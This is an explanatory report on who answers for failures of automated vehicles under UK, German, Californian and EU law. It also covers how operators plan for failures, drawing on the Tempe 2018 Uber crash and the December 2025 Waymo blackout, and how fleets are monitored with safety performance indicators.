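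A private agreement binds only those who signed it, so the law has to settle most of what a company owes to a passing cyclist. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) creates two roles. The authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally. The licensed no-user-in-charge operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in control. Both must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A public register will name the self-driving entity for each authorisation, so the cyclist will not have to work out who made the software.

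For the vans, the developer would probably be the self-driving entity and the parcel company the operator. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*, the operator handles the tasks other than driving, such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy. One firm can hold both roles, and in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* the Department for Transport promises an integrated scheme for firms that do. It will be a crime to put a vehicle on the road with nobody able to control it, unless it has an authorised system and a licensed operator oversees the journey. If a vehicle used illegally in this way kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

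If a van does something that would be a traffic offence for a human driver, the government can order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat (a compliance notice), make good the harm (a redress notice) or pay a penalty. Redress can cover "inconvenience or annoyance" to road users as well as loss and damage, so a company might have to provide it if its van held up a fire engine. The government can also suspend the vehicle's authorisation while it investigates a suspected offence.

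The self-driving entity escapes these notices if the operator's breach of its own requirements "wholly caused" the offence. The word "wholly" will probably matter a great deal. For example, the parcel company might fail to clean road salt off a camera, and the van might then hit a cyclist. If the software should have prevented the van from driving with a dirty camera, the operator did not wholly cause the offence, and the developer remains answerable. The operator can also be answerable for breaking its licence requirements.

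Some vehicles will carry a person who can take the controls but need not do so while the system is on. This "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, for example if it runs a red light. The immunity normally ends once the vehicle has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or offences that arise because the person walked away from a badly parked vehicle. It also doesn't protect someone who tampers with the equipment to make the system run outside its authorised conditions. The FIA, the international motoring federation, wants the same principle everywhere. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the federation's advocacy director argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving.

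### Candour about safety

The person who answers for a failure often holds most of the evidence about it. The UK Parliament therefore made it a crime for self-driving entities, operators, and companies applying to become either to give the government false or misleading safety-relevant information, or to withhold such information when required to provide it. Information is safety-relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

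Lawyers often call this a duty of candour, but a company that stays silent commits an offence only if a regulation or an official notice required it to speak. An accurate but incomplete account is riskier than silence because it can still mislead. American regulators faced that problem with Cruise after its collision in October 2023.

The government may also require each company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company breaks the rules on safety information, the nominated person also commits the offence unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. The company has a similar defence, but courts must ignore it when they judge the nominated person. So, in principle, a court could acquit the company and convict the nominated person. A senior manager is guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

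### Late 2026: roles without holders

Little of the British system is in force yet. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the permit scheme for passenger services began on 15 May 2026, while much of the rest still depends on secondary legislation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on a draft closed only on 9 September. Official guidance, the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, gives 2027 as the year for implementing the Act, and TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* puts the regulations in the second half of that year. Until then, Britain will have no authorised self-driving entities. The parcel company cannot use the new permits because they cover only passenger services.

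Uber and the British developer Wayve began selling rides in London on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that they did so under ordinary private hire licences. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the whole journey even while the software drives. At the time, no operator in London had finished the first stage of the process for a driverless permit.

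A driverless passenger service in London will also need the consent of Transport for London, which gives the city a power that San Francisco lacked. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends that Transport for London ask for clear plans for sharing data and dealing with emergency services. Transport for London can influence the permit only through its consent, so it would be wise to get those commitments in writing before consenting.

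### Germany, California and the European Union

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle's keeper, which would be the parcel company, must maintain it, ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties and insure the supervisor as well. The keeper also pays for injuries whether or not it was at fault, up to €10 million for an accident involving an autonomous system. A German cyclist could therefore claim from the parcel company without proving anything about the vehicle's software, and the company could then claim against the developer.

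In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has allowed police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice carries no fine of its own and does not compensate anyone. The DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit, so the notice matters only if the DMV looks for patterns and acts on them.

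The European Union has concentrated on compensation. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Under the older directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. This is a large change for the vans, which get new software every month.

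A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. When several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but it would not compensate a fire service that loses ten minutes behind a stopped van.

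These rules cover different issues, so a company that operates a fleet in several countries cannot rely on a single list of accountable parties. In Germany, the parcel company would be the first to pay an injured cyclist, but under the EU directive it would normally owe nothing unless it had substantially modified the vans.

### The records that settle who answers

Accountability depends on being able to reconstruct what happened. An event data recorder, which many ordinary cars already have, stores the vehicle's speed, braking and steering for a few seconds around a crash, but it cannot show whether a person or a computer was driving. UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, therefore requires a second device, the data storage system for automated driving. This device must log each time the automated driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take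 over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a serious failure. Each entry records the date, time and software in use. The UN's wider rules of June 2026 also require such a device.

Insurers need log entries to decide who pays. In UK Parliament's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a British minister noted that they would need timestamped data showing whether the system was active. In a van with nobody inside, the system is almost always active, so records of what remote staff saw and did are more useful. German law covers some of this by requiring the keeper to store the supervisor's interventions and the quality of the data connection.

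Timing can decide a case. Regulation 157 requires times accurate to within one second, but a van turning at 15 miles an hour covers about 22 feet in that time. If a remote operator approved the turn, a log this coarse may not show whether the van received the approval before or after it moved into the cyclist's path. The parcel company should keep the clocks in the van and the control centre synchronised to a small fraction of a second.

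A decision log stores what the software detected, how it classified each object, where it expected the object to go and which action it chose. The company needs similar records of human decisions, such as who approved version 5.3 of the software and what evidence they had seen. The version history should cover the cameras and maps as well as the driving software. Otherwise, if the camera maker changed its image processing two days before a collision, nobody could show it. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the draft British safety principles include explainability. That would make these records more important.

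The vans produce too much sensor data to keep all of it, so engineers choose events that trigger a permanent recording, such as hard braking. But a van that fails to detect a cyclist doesn't brake, so it may pass within inches and delete the recording overnight. The company can reduce this problem by also saving a random sample of ordinary driving and the data for any place and time that a member of the public complains about.

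### Openness against security, privacy and trade secrets

After a collision, an injured cyclist's lawyer will want the vehicle's decision log. The developer will object that the log reveals how the software works. Releasing it may also help an attacker, and the camera recordings show the faces of bystanders. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* describes how the TIGARS team met this conflict while building a general assurance case that combined IEC 62853 with a British code of practice on security. The team concluded that applying accountability to the official approval and inspection of vehicles means balancing transparency against security, privacy and intellectual property. They left the trade-offs to consensus building, which is sensible but limited, because someone who has already been injured is in a poor position to negotiate.

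The UK Parliament gave considerable weight to secrecy. Regulations that require companies to share data must state the purpose, and anyone who receives the data commits an offence by using it for another purpose without legal authority. Disclosure that would harm a company's commercial interests is generally allowed only if it is necessary for the stated purpose. EU courts must also protect trade secrets, but a manufacturer that withholds evidence after a court order will probably lose the case.

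Different people can have different levels of access. TIGARS planned a shared platform on which each stakeholder's authority would determine which evidence they could see. For the vans, the regulator could inspect everything, and the public could see the number of incidents and the findings of each investigation. An injured cyclist could have the complete record of their own collision, with other people's faces blurred. An independent expert should decide what to remove from the cyclist's copy, since the developer has a reason to remove too much.

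Fear of blame also leads people to withhold information. The British Act provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without determining blame or liability, as aviation investigators do. An engineer may tell such an inspector about an ignored warning but not tell a prosecutor. Prosecutors are still needed, as one American case shows.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in November 2019.

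The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It could not recognise her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. When it finally identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld braking for one second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. In simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

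Uber's self-driving division had gaps in its management as well as its software. It had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of the remaining drivers. The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and inadequate safety culture, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight.

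Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was the only person charged. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

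In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even when that person had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which attention settled on the operators and pilots even though confusing automation had shaped their mistakes.

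Tempe fits this account only partly. Vasquez had real control and a clear duty, and a driver who had watched the road would probably have avoided the collision. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and Uber had removed both the colleague and the backup braking that could have compensated for this weakness. Several failures were necessary for Herzberg's death, but prosecutors pursued only the one by Vasquez, an hourly worker.

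The British Act would not have protected Vasquez, because its immunity covers only users of authorised vehicles. The drivers in London's Wayve cars are in a similar legal position today. The nominated person who answers for a company's safety information could become another crumple zone, especially if the company chooses a junior employee who cannot overrule anyone. Remote operators are the people most exposed in the case of the vans. The parcel company's agreements should make the company answerable for an operator's honest mistake and limit how many vans one person looks after.

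### One accountable party or several

Several firms share control of each van, and the cyclist cannot tell whose mistake caused an injury. The simplest solution is to make one firm accountable for all of them. The cyclist then brings only one claim and does not have to pay experts to compare a camera fault with a software fault. The accountable firm also has a strong reason to choose reliable suppliers, test their parts and demand records from them. Without such a rule, each firm can blame the others, and claims take longer when more firms are involved.

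The main argument against making a single party accountable is that the others may take less care. Suppose the camera maker could spend $20,000 on testing an update and so remove a 5% chance of a $1 million injury claim. The test would save the group $50,000 in expected claims. But if the developer pays every claim and cannot recover the money, the camera maker saves $20,000 by skipping the test. A penalty in the supply contract would deter this only if the developer has the bargaining power to include it and can find out later what the camera maker did. A large developer may also misuse such contracts to push the whole risk onto a small supplier that could never pay. If the single accountable party goes bankrupt, the cyclist has nobody to claim from.

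It is best for an injured cyclist to have one firm or insurer that pays promptly, and for the firms to divide the cost afterwards according to what each of them did. Britain already has part of this arrangement. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays people injured while the vehicle was driving itself, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The EU's Product Liability Directive similarly lets the cyclist claim in full from any liable firm. The firms can divide the cost fairly only if they have kept version histories and logs that show who changed what.

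Unlike with compensation, regulators should penalise each company for its own failures, because fining one firm for another's negligence does not deter the negligent firm. The British Act does this by separating the self-driving entity from the operator. The weakness of that separation is that, after a collision like the one with the salt-covered camera, each firm can argue that the other should have prevented it. The developer and the parcel company would do well to settle in their contract who cleans the cameras, how dirty a camera may get before the van must stop, and who checks.

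## Preparing for failures and responding to them

A contract can specify who cleans a van's cameras and who pays if nobody does, but it cannot determine what the van should do when a camera fails halfway round a roundabout. Failure response covers this. IEC defines it as beginning "immediately when a failure is predicted or detected" and including both limiting the harm and accounting for the failure. Doing this well requires a plan made in advance.

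### Planning around functions

The parcel company first identifies its key functions, which it must protect for the service to continue. It might decide that vans must not hit anyone, that they must not hold up emergency vehicles, and that staff must always be able to find and move a van. Prompt delivery would rank lower, because customers can usually wait for a parcel.

Engineers then list foreseeable faults and the errors and failures that follow from them. Road salt on a camera is a fault. It leads to an error when a cyclist is missing from the software's picture of the road, and to a failure when the van turns across the cyclist's path. The list should also include precursors, which are early signs of trouble, such as a camera that picks out cyclists a little later each day. The company plans a specific response to each fault:

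| Foreseeable fault | Precursor | Specific response |
|---|---|---|
| Salt covers a side camera | The camera picks out cyclists later than usual | Avoid turns across cycle lanes; clean the camera at the next stop |
| The van loses contact with the control centre | Messages arrive late | Drive to the next parking place on the route and wait |
| The main computer fails | The computer overheats | The backup computer parks the van |
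| A fire crew closes a street | The fire service sends an alert | Reroute vans; any van already there leaves by the nearest exit |

The company also needs a default response for any failure not listed in the table, and it has to work before anyone has diagnosed the problem. A van that cannot interpret its sensor readings might slow down, clear any junction it has entered, park out of the way and call for help. The control centre needs a default too. It could, for example, stop sending out vans whenever five of them halt unexpectedly within ten minutes, and look for the reason afterwards.

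IEC organises the plan around functions because nobody can prevent a cause they have not thought of. A company can still plan for losing a function, by arranging to restore it quickly or have something else take over. For example, vans may lose contact with the control centre because of a cut cable, a failed phone mast, an expired security certificate or a flood in the server room. A plan for "no contact, whatever the reason" covers all of these and any cause nobody foresaw.

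The list of functions can be incomplete too. For example, a company might not think of keeping out of the way of fire engines, and so not plan for it. But a fire officer can read a list of functions in a few minutes and point out what is missing, which nobody could do with a list of every possible cause. Engineers still have to study causes, because a backup is useless if whatever disables the main system also disables the backup.

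When a failure occurs, staff carry out the plan and keep as much of the service going as they can, which IEC calls graceful degradation. They then recover the vans and restore the rest of the service, which may have to change. For example, the vans need new routes if the city has permanently closed the ring road. IEC notes that even the definition of normal operation changes over time. Finally, the company explains the failure to everyone it owes an explanation and changes the system to prevent a repeat.

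### What a van can do by itself

A van has to detect a fault before it can respond. It can compare readings from different sensors, check that each computer is sending its regular heartbeat signal, and look for impossible readings, such as a parked car that jumps ten feet sideways.

Redundancy gives the van a second way to perform a function. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* recommends backups that differ from the main part, and warns against assuming that failures are independent. Two identical computers running the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same time. Using different parts reduces that risk, but it makes the van more complex and may give attackers more ways in.

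An autonomous delivery van that has lost only some of its abilities can continue in degraded operation. If one side camera is dirty, for example, it might keep delivering at low speed, using only streets where it never has to turn across a cycle lane.

When the van cannot safely continue, it falls back to a mitigated risk condition (MRC), a stable state with lower risk, usually a stop. Many texts call this a "minimal risk condition", but that term is too optimistic because a stopped vehicle can still be in a dangerous place.

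People can also help from a distance. A British paper for the UN's experts, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, distinguishes four kinds of remote support:

- Remote fleet management means observing vehicles without driving them.
- Remote assistance gives a vehicle information while it continues to drive itself.
- Remote driving puts a distant person in control.
- Remote termination switches off automated driving until someone lifts the order.

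The parcel company has to know whether its plan relies on a remote driver or a remote assistant. A driver needs a fast and steady connection throughout, while an assistant may only have to send a single yes or no.

### Where stopping does harm

A van that stops in a live lane on a fast road may be safe from its own faults, but a lorry could still hit it from behind. If it stops on a railway crossing, it is in the path of any oncoming train. At a fire, it may block the fire engine's access to a hydrant. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. Pulling over can also injure people, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

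Engineers need to rank the places where an autonomous vehicle could stop after a failure and give it enough backup capability to reach a good one. For example, a 20-foot van travelling at 15 miles an hour takes nearly four seconds to clear a railway crossing 60 feet wide, so its backup power and steering must last at least that long after the main system fails. The van should also wait before the crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

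The UN rules of June 2026 leave much of this open. *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft by the engineering society SAE, points out that the text does not define an unsafe stop location. In October 2026 the United Kingdom was still raising questions about the definition of a minimal risk condition, how to assess its risk and what must happen after a vehicle reaches one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom also found no provisions for reactivating the driving system once a fault has cleared.

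Under draft guidance on the rules, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also summarises, vehicles should respond to instructions from road safety agents, such as a police officer telling a vehicle to move or to avoid a road. The manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the vehicle. Both methods require an available person, who may be hard to find in an emergency.

### The TIGARS parcel service

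The TIGARS project tried out failure response on a fictional service much like the parcel company's. A sender loads a package into a driverless vehicle and uses a smartphone to request delivery. An operator accepts the request and sends the vehicle, and an app tells the recipient when it arrives. If the vehicle breaks down on the way, the operator tries to restart it and arranges another vehicle if that fails. Ten initial specifications covered these steps, the reports of success or failure, and the development department's duty to correct serious faults.

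The team diagrammed the service using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). A FRAM diagram shows each function with its inputs and outputs and, where relevant, the resources it uses, the conditions it needs and whatever controls it. The team coloured each function by the party responsible for it. While drawing the diagram, the team found that several important functions were missing, before it had turned to IEC 62853.

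They then turned the standard's outcomes into goals for the service. For example, the company had to identify the key functions that would keep deliveries going, and prepare both specific responses to expected faults and a default response to unexpected ones. The team checked each goal against the specifications. If the service did not meet a goal and there was no good reason for the gap, they revised the goal or added a specification, then checked again. By the end they had added more than 20 specifications, but several goals remained wholly or partly unmet:

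| Goal | Why it stayed unmet |
|---|---|
| Identify the key functions and decide how far to protect them | The team had only brainstormed about hazards; the service needed a detailed analysis |
| Identify faults and their precursors, and agree on how to treat them | This needed a detailed analysis of both the service and the vehicle; work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 would help |
| Respond flexibly | Only experience over the life cycle, especially in operation, can show this |
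| Give stakeholders the information they need | This also depends on accountability achievement and change accommodation, which the trial did not cover in depth |
| Sustain trust in the service | This also needs evidence from operation |

The gap in the top row is the most serious, because all the later planning depends on knowing which functions to protect. The team also narrowed two outcomes when they rewrote them. IEC 62853 calls for mitigating the immediate harm of failures, but the team's version only provides for resuming deliveries and compensating users. The standard also calls for explaining the response to "society in general", but the team's version only provides for informing users, developers and maintainers. Neither of the team's versions covers an injured cyclist or a fire crew stuck behind a van. The team may just have been writing briefly, but a company that copied these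 goals would leave out the people whom failures could harm most.

The team considered the method effective because it had improved the specifications, but IEC 62853 has so many detailed requirements that it was hard to apply in the car industry.

Their advice to start from the whole service affects what engineers plan for. Suppose the parcel company requires that no van hold up a fire engine for more than two minutes. The van must park clear of the road if it can, the control centre must answer the fire service's call, and a recovery crew must be close by. An engineer who started with the van might overlook the need to answer that call. The team treats machine learning as just one way of building a component, so engineers should analyse its failures at the level of the surrounding system and report the results to those responsible for the service.

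The initial specifications dealt with one broken vehicle at a time. Sending a replacement is sensible when a vehicle has a flat battery, but it makes matters worse if whatever stopped the first vehicle will also stop the replacement.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E left nearly a third of San Francisco without power. Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until the answer comes. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

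- From noon, some signals were dark, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities were losing power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the replies slowed down.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park cars or return them to depots.
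- The next day, service resumed except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under state rules as needing outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car, though KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a city agency, both describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

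More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers moved two more. These figures don't show how long the cars were stopped, and Waymo declined to tell the city how long they had obstructed traffic.

The transportation authority found that at least three cars had directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Meanwhile, an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

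Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time too many cars requested them at once. Waymo also said that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

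This is close to what the IEC calls an interaction error, which arises between parts that each work as specified. According to Waymo, a car that stopped and asked for help was doing what its designers intended, and so was an assistant who answered the requests in turn. Tests of a single car would probably not have found the problem.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's own timeline supports him. The signals had been dark for five hours before the requests surged, and Waymo's buildings had been losing power for two hours. Waymo's cars coped well until 5 p.m., and suspending service whenever a few signals failed would strand many passengers unnecessarily. But Waymo could still have prepared during the afternoon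 for a surge.

### How one cause overloads remote staff

Companies can easily underestimate this danger if they plan from ordinary breakdowns. Suppose each of the parcel company's 200 vans has a 1% chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, the company will recover two vans a day on average, and ten or more on the same day less than once in 50 years. But a power cut or a bad map update could stop ten vans within a minute.

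The control centre faces a similar problem. Suppose it has four assistants, each of whom takes a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 240 an hour. On a normal day, each van asks for help once every two hours, so the fleet makes 100 requests an hour and the vans hardly wait.

During a power cut, each moving van sends a request for help every 20 minutes because it keeps reaching traffic lights that are out. If all 200 vans kept moving, they would send 600 requests an hour. But a waiting van sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 80 vans are moving. Those 80 send 240 requests an hour, which is as fast as requests are answered. The other 120 vans are stopped in the road, each for about half an hour.

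Doubling the number of assistants to eight would leave 40 vans waiting for five minutes each. But if engineers could improve the vans so that each requested help only once an hour, the original four assistants would be enough, with a typical wait of about a minute. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but it may not be on a day when hundreds of cars meet the same problem.

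Stopped vehicles can also block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, this happened to some robotaxis in San Francisco, so staff may have had to move particular cars first to free the rest. An assistant who sees one car at a time cannot easily work out which to move first.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which lets its cars cross dark signals there with fewer checks. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

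Reducing the number of confirmation checks removes a safeguard along with the bottleneck. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can cross safely without it. If none of them ended in a collision, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about one in 2,300 crossings, by the rule of 3/n. This is not very reassuring for a fleet that can make 7,000 crossings in a day. Remote staff had also confirmed some of those crossings, so the record does not show how the cars perform alone.

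Communication with the emergency services is still a weak point. Since July 2026, California has required operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher had spent more than 50 minutes on hold. The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted Waymo's software to receive their warnings about areas to avoid directly from them, but Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing.

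Waymo was slow to explain the failure in full. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in early January the company told the state commission that the number of stops was confidential. Waymo released the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold similar data in future. Under IEC's definition, responding to a failure includes accounting for it, so the plan should specify which figures the company will publish and how soon.

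In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the power cut in a protest because it feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks. Commission staff rejected the protest on much the same grounds as San Francisco's in 2023, and approved the expansion in August. The approval is evidence that Waymo has a plan, but not that the plan would work with hundreds of cars waiting for a response.

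Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would probably be a harder test. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo does not mention this as a cause of the delays in its filing, but extra remote staff cannot help a vehicle that has no connection.

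The United Kingdom has suggested that the UN consider requirements for vehicles when remote support fails to arrive as expected, and the European Commission has proposed emergency recovery plans for fleet-level failures. The parcel company can run its own test before either proposal becomes a rule. It could put a safety driver in each of 20 vans early one Sunday, cut their link to the control centre without warning, and count how many park without blocking a traffic lane, a railway crossing or the fire station.

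## Monitoring the system in service

A Sunday drill tests one version of the vans in conditions that the company chose. The company has to compare its assurance case with what the vans do on the road to find out whether the case holds for the rest of the year. Engineers need to decide in advance which numbers would show that a claim in the case is wrong.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a number tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which its value casts doubt on that claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to UL 4600, which separates SPIs from ordinary performance figures. Parcels delivered per hour is an ordinary figure because no value would contradict a safety claim.

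SPIs also differ from the checks that a vehicle runs on itself while driving. Schubert and colleagues mention that Zoox, a robotaxi company, has a "robot monitor" that keeps an overall assessment of a vehicle's hardware and software. A bad reading from that monitor is a reason to stop one car, while a bad SPI is a reason to doubt the company's public claims about the whole fleet.

### Choosing claims and thresholds

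The company should start with the claims most likely to be wrong. These include claims with little evidence, such as the one based on 3,000 turns on a test track, and claims that depend on others, such as the city or the camera maker. Herd and colleagues describe a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy for finding such claims. For each claim in the case, engineers ask what could happen in operation that would count against it, then work out what data would reveal it.

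For the vans, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the case | Indicator and threshold | Kind | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vans make at most one false emergency stop per 10,000 miles | 105 or more false stops in a month | Leading | Halt the release of new software; find the cause within a week |
| Turning vans rarely pass close to cyclists | 56 or more passes within a metre in a month, against 40 predicted | Leading | No turns across cycle lanes at the junctions concerned |
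| Cyclists on the ring road have their own lane | Any stretch where the cameras find no lane | Leading | Avoid that stretch until someone has inspected it |
| The side camera delivers an image within a tenth of a second | More than one late image in 100,000 | Leading | Return to the camera's previous software |
| The vans injure at most four cyclists per 10 million miles | Five or more injured cyclists in 12 months | Lagging | Publish an explanation; limit turns until the cause is clear |

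Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators count events that may come before harm, such as near misses, traffic violations or objects that the software classifies with low confidence. The British transport research organisation TRL argues in *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* that regulators need both kinds rather than a single measure based on crash statistics. Injuries are too rare to give an early warning, but a rise in close passes matters only if it makes injuries more likely.

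The company needs to agree on the responses in the last column before it has any data. If it waits until the vans have made 110 false stops in a month, a manager under pressure to deliver parcels can easily find a reason to wait for another month's figures. The agreement should also name the person who carries out each response.

An indicator can fail too. If the staff who review recordings fall behind, the count of false stops drops and the vans appear to be improving. Herd and colleagues cite a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues for "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. The parcel company could track how many emergency stops are still awaiting review and treat that month's count of false stops as unknown if there are more than ten.

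### How long a rise in false stops can go unnoticed

A false emergency stop, one that a van makes with nothing in its way, is dangerous mainly because the driver behind does not expect it. The fleet drives about 833,000 miles a month, so at one false stop per 10,000 miles the company should expect about 83 a month. If the stops are independent, chance variation gives this count a standard deviation of about nine, the square root of 83, so a month with 92 stops is unremarkable.

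With the alarm set at 105 a month, a fleet that exactly meets its claim sets it off in about 1.2% of months, or once in seven years. If a new version of the software raises the true rate by 20%, the expected number becomes 100 a month, and the chance of 105 or more is only 32%. The alarm then takes about three months to sound on average, and there is a 10% chance that it does not sound within six. A monthly update will probably have replaced the faulty version before anyone notices, though later versions may have the same fault.

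A 50% rise would set off the alarm in the first month 97% of the time. For smaller rises the company can lower the threshold or count for longer:

| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 105 or more stops in a month | 1.2% | 32% |
| 95 or more stops in a month | 11% | 70% |
| 288 or more stops in three months | 1% | 76% |

It could use all three thresholds. At 95 stops, an engineer might spend a day reviewing the recordings, which is little enough work that one or two false alarms a year would be acceptable. Reaching either of the two higher thresholds would halt the release of new software.

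These thresholds compare the vans with the claim, which may be loose. If the vans normally make 42 false stops a month and start making 84, something has clearly changed, but no alarm sounds because the claim still holds. The company therefore needs another threshold based on the fleet's own history. If nothing had changed in this fleet, an alarm set at 58 stops would sound in about 1% of months.

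Reviewers also have to decide which stops were false, because a van that brakes for a shadow logs the shadow as an obstacle. If they wrongly accept one false stop in five as justified, a true figure of 100 is recorded as 80, which hides the 20% rise. Two people could independently review the same sample each month to show how often this happens.

### Whether near misses predict crashes

A leading indicator is useful only if it has some connection with crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test that the European Commission presented to the UN's experts in October 2026. The test used data from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Two of the indicators were distance headway (the gap to the vehicle in front) and time-to-collision (how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or course).

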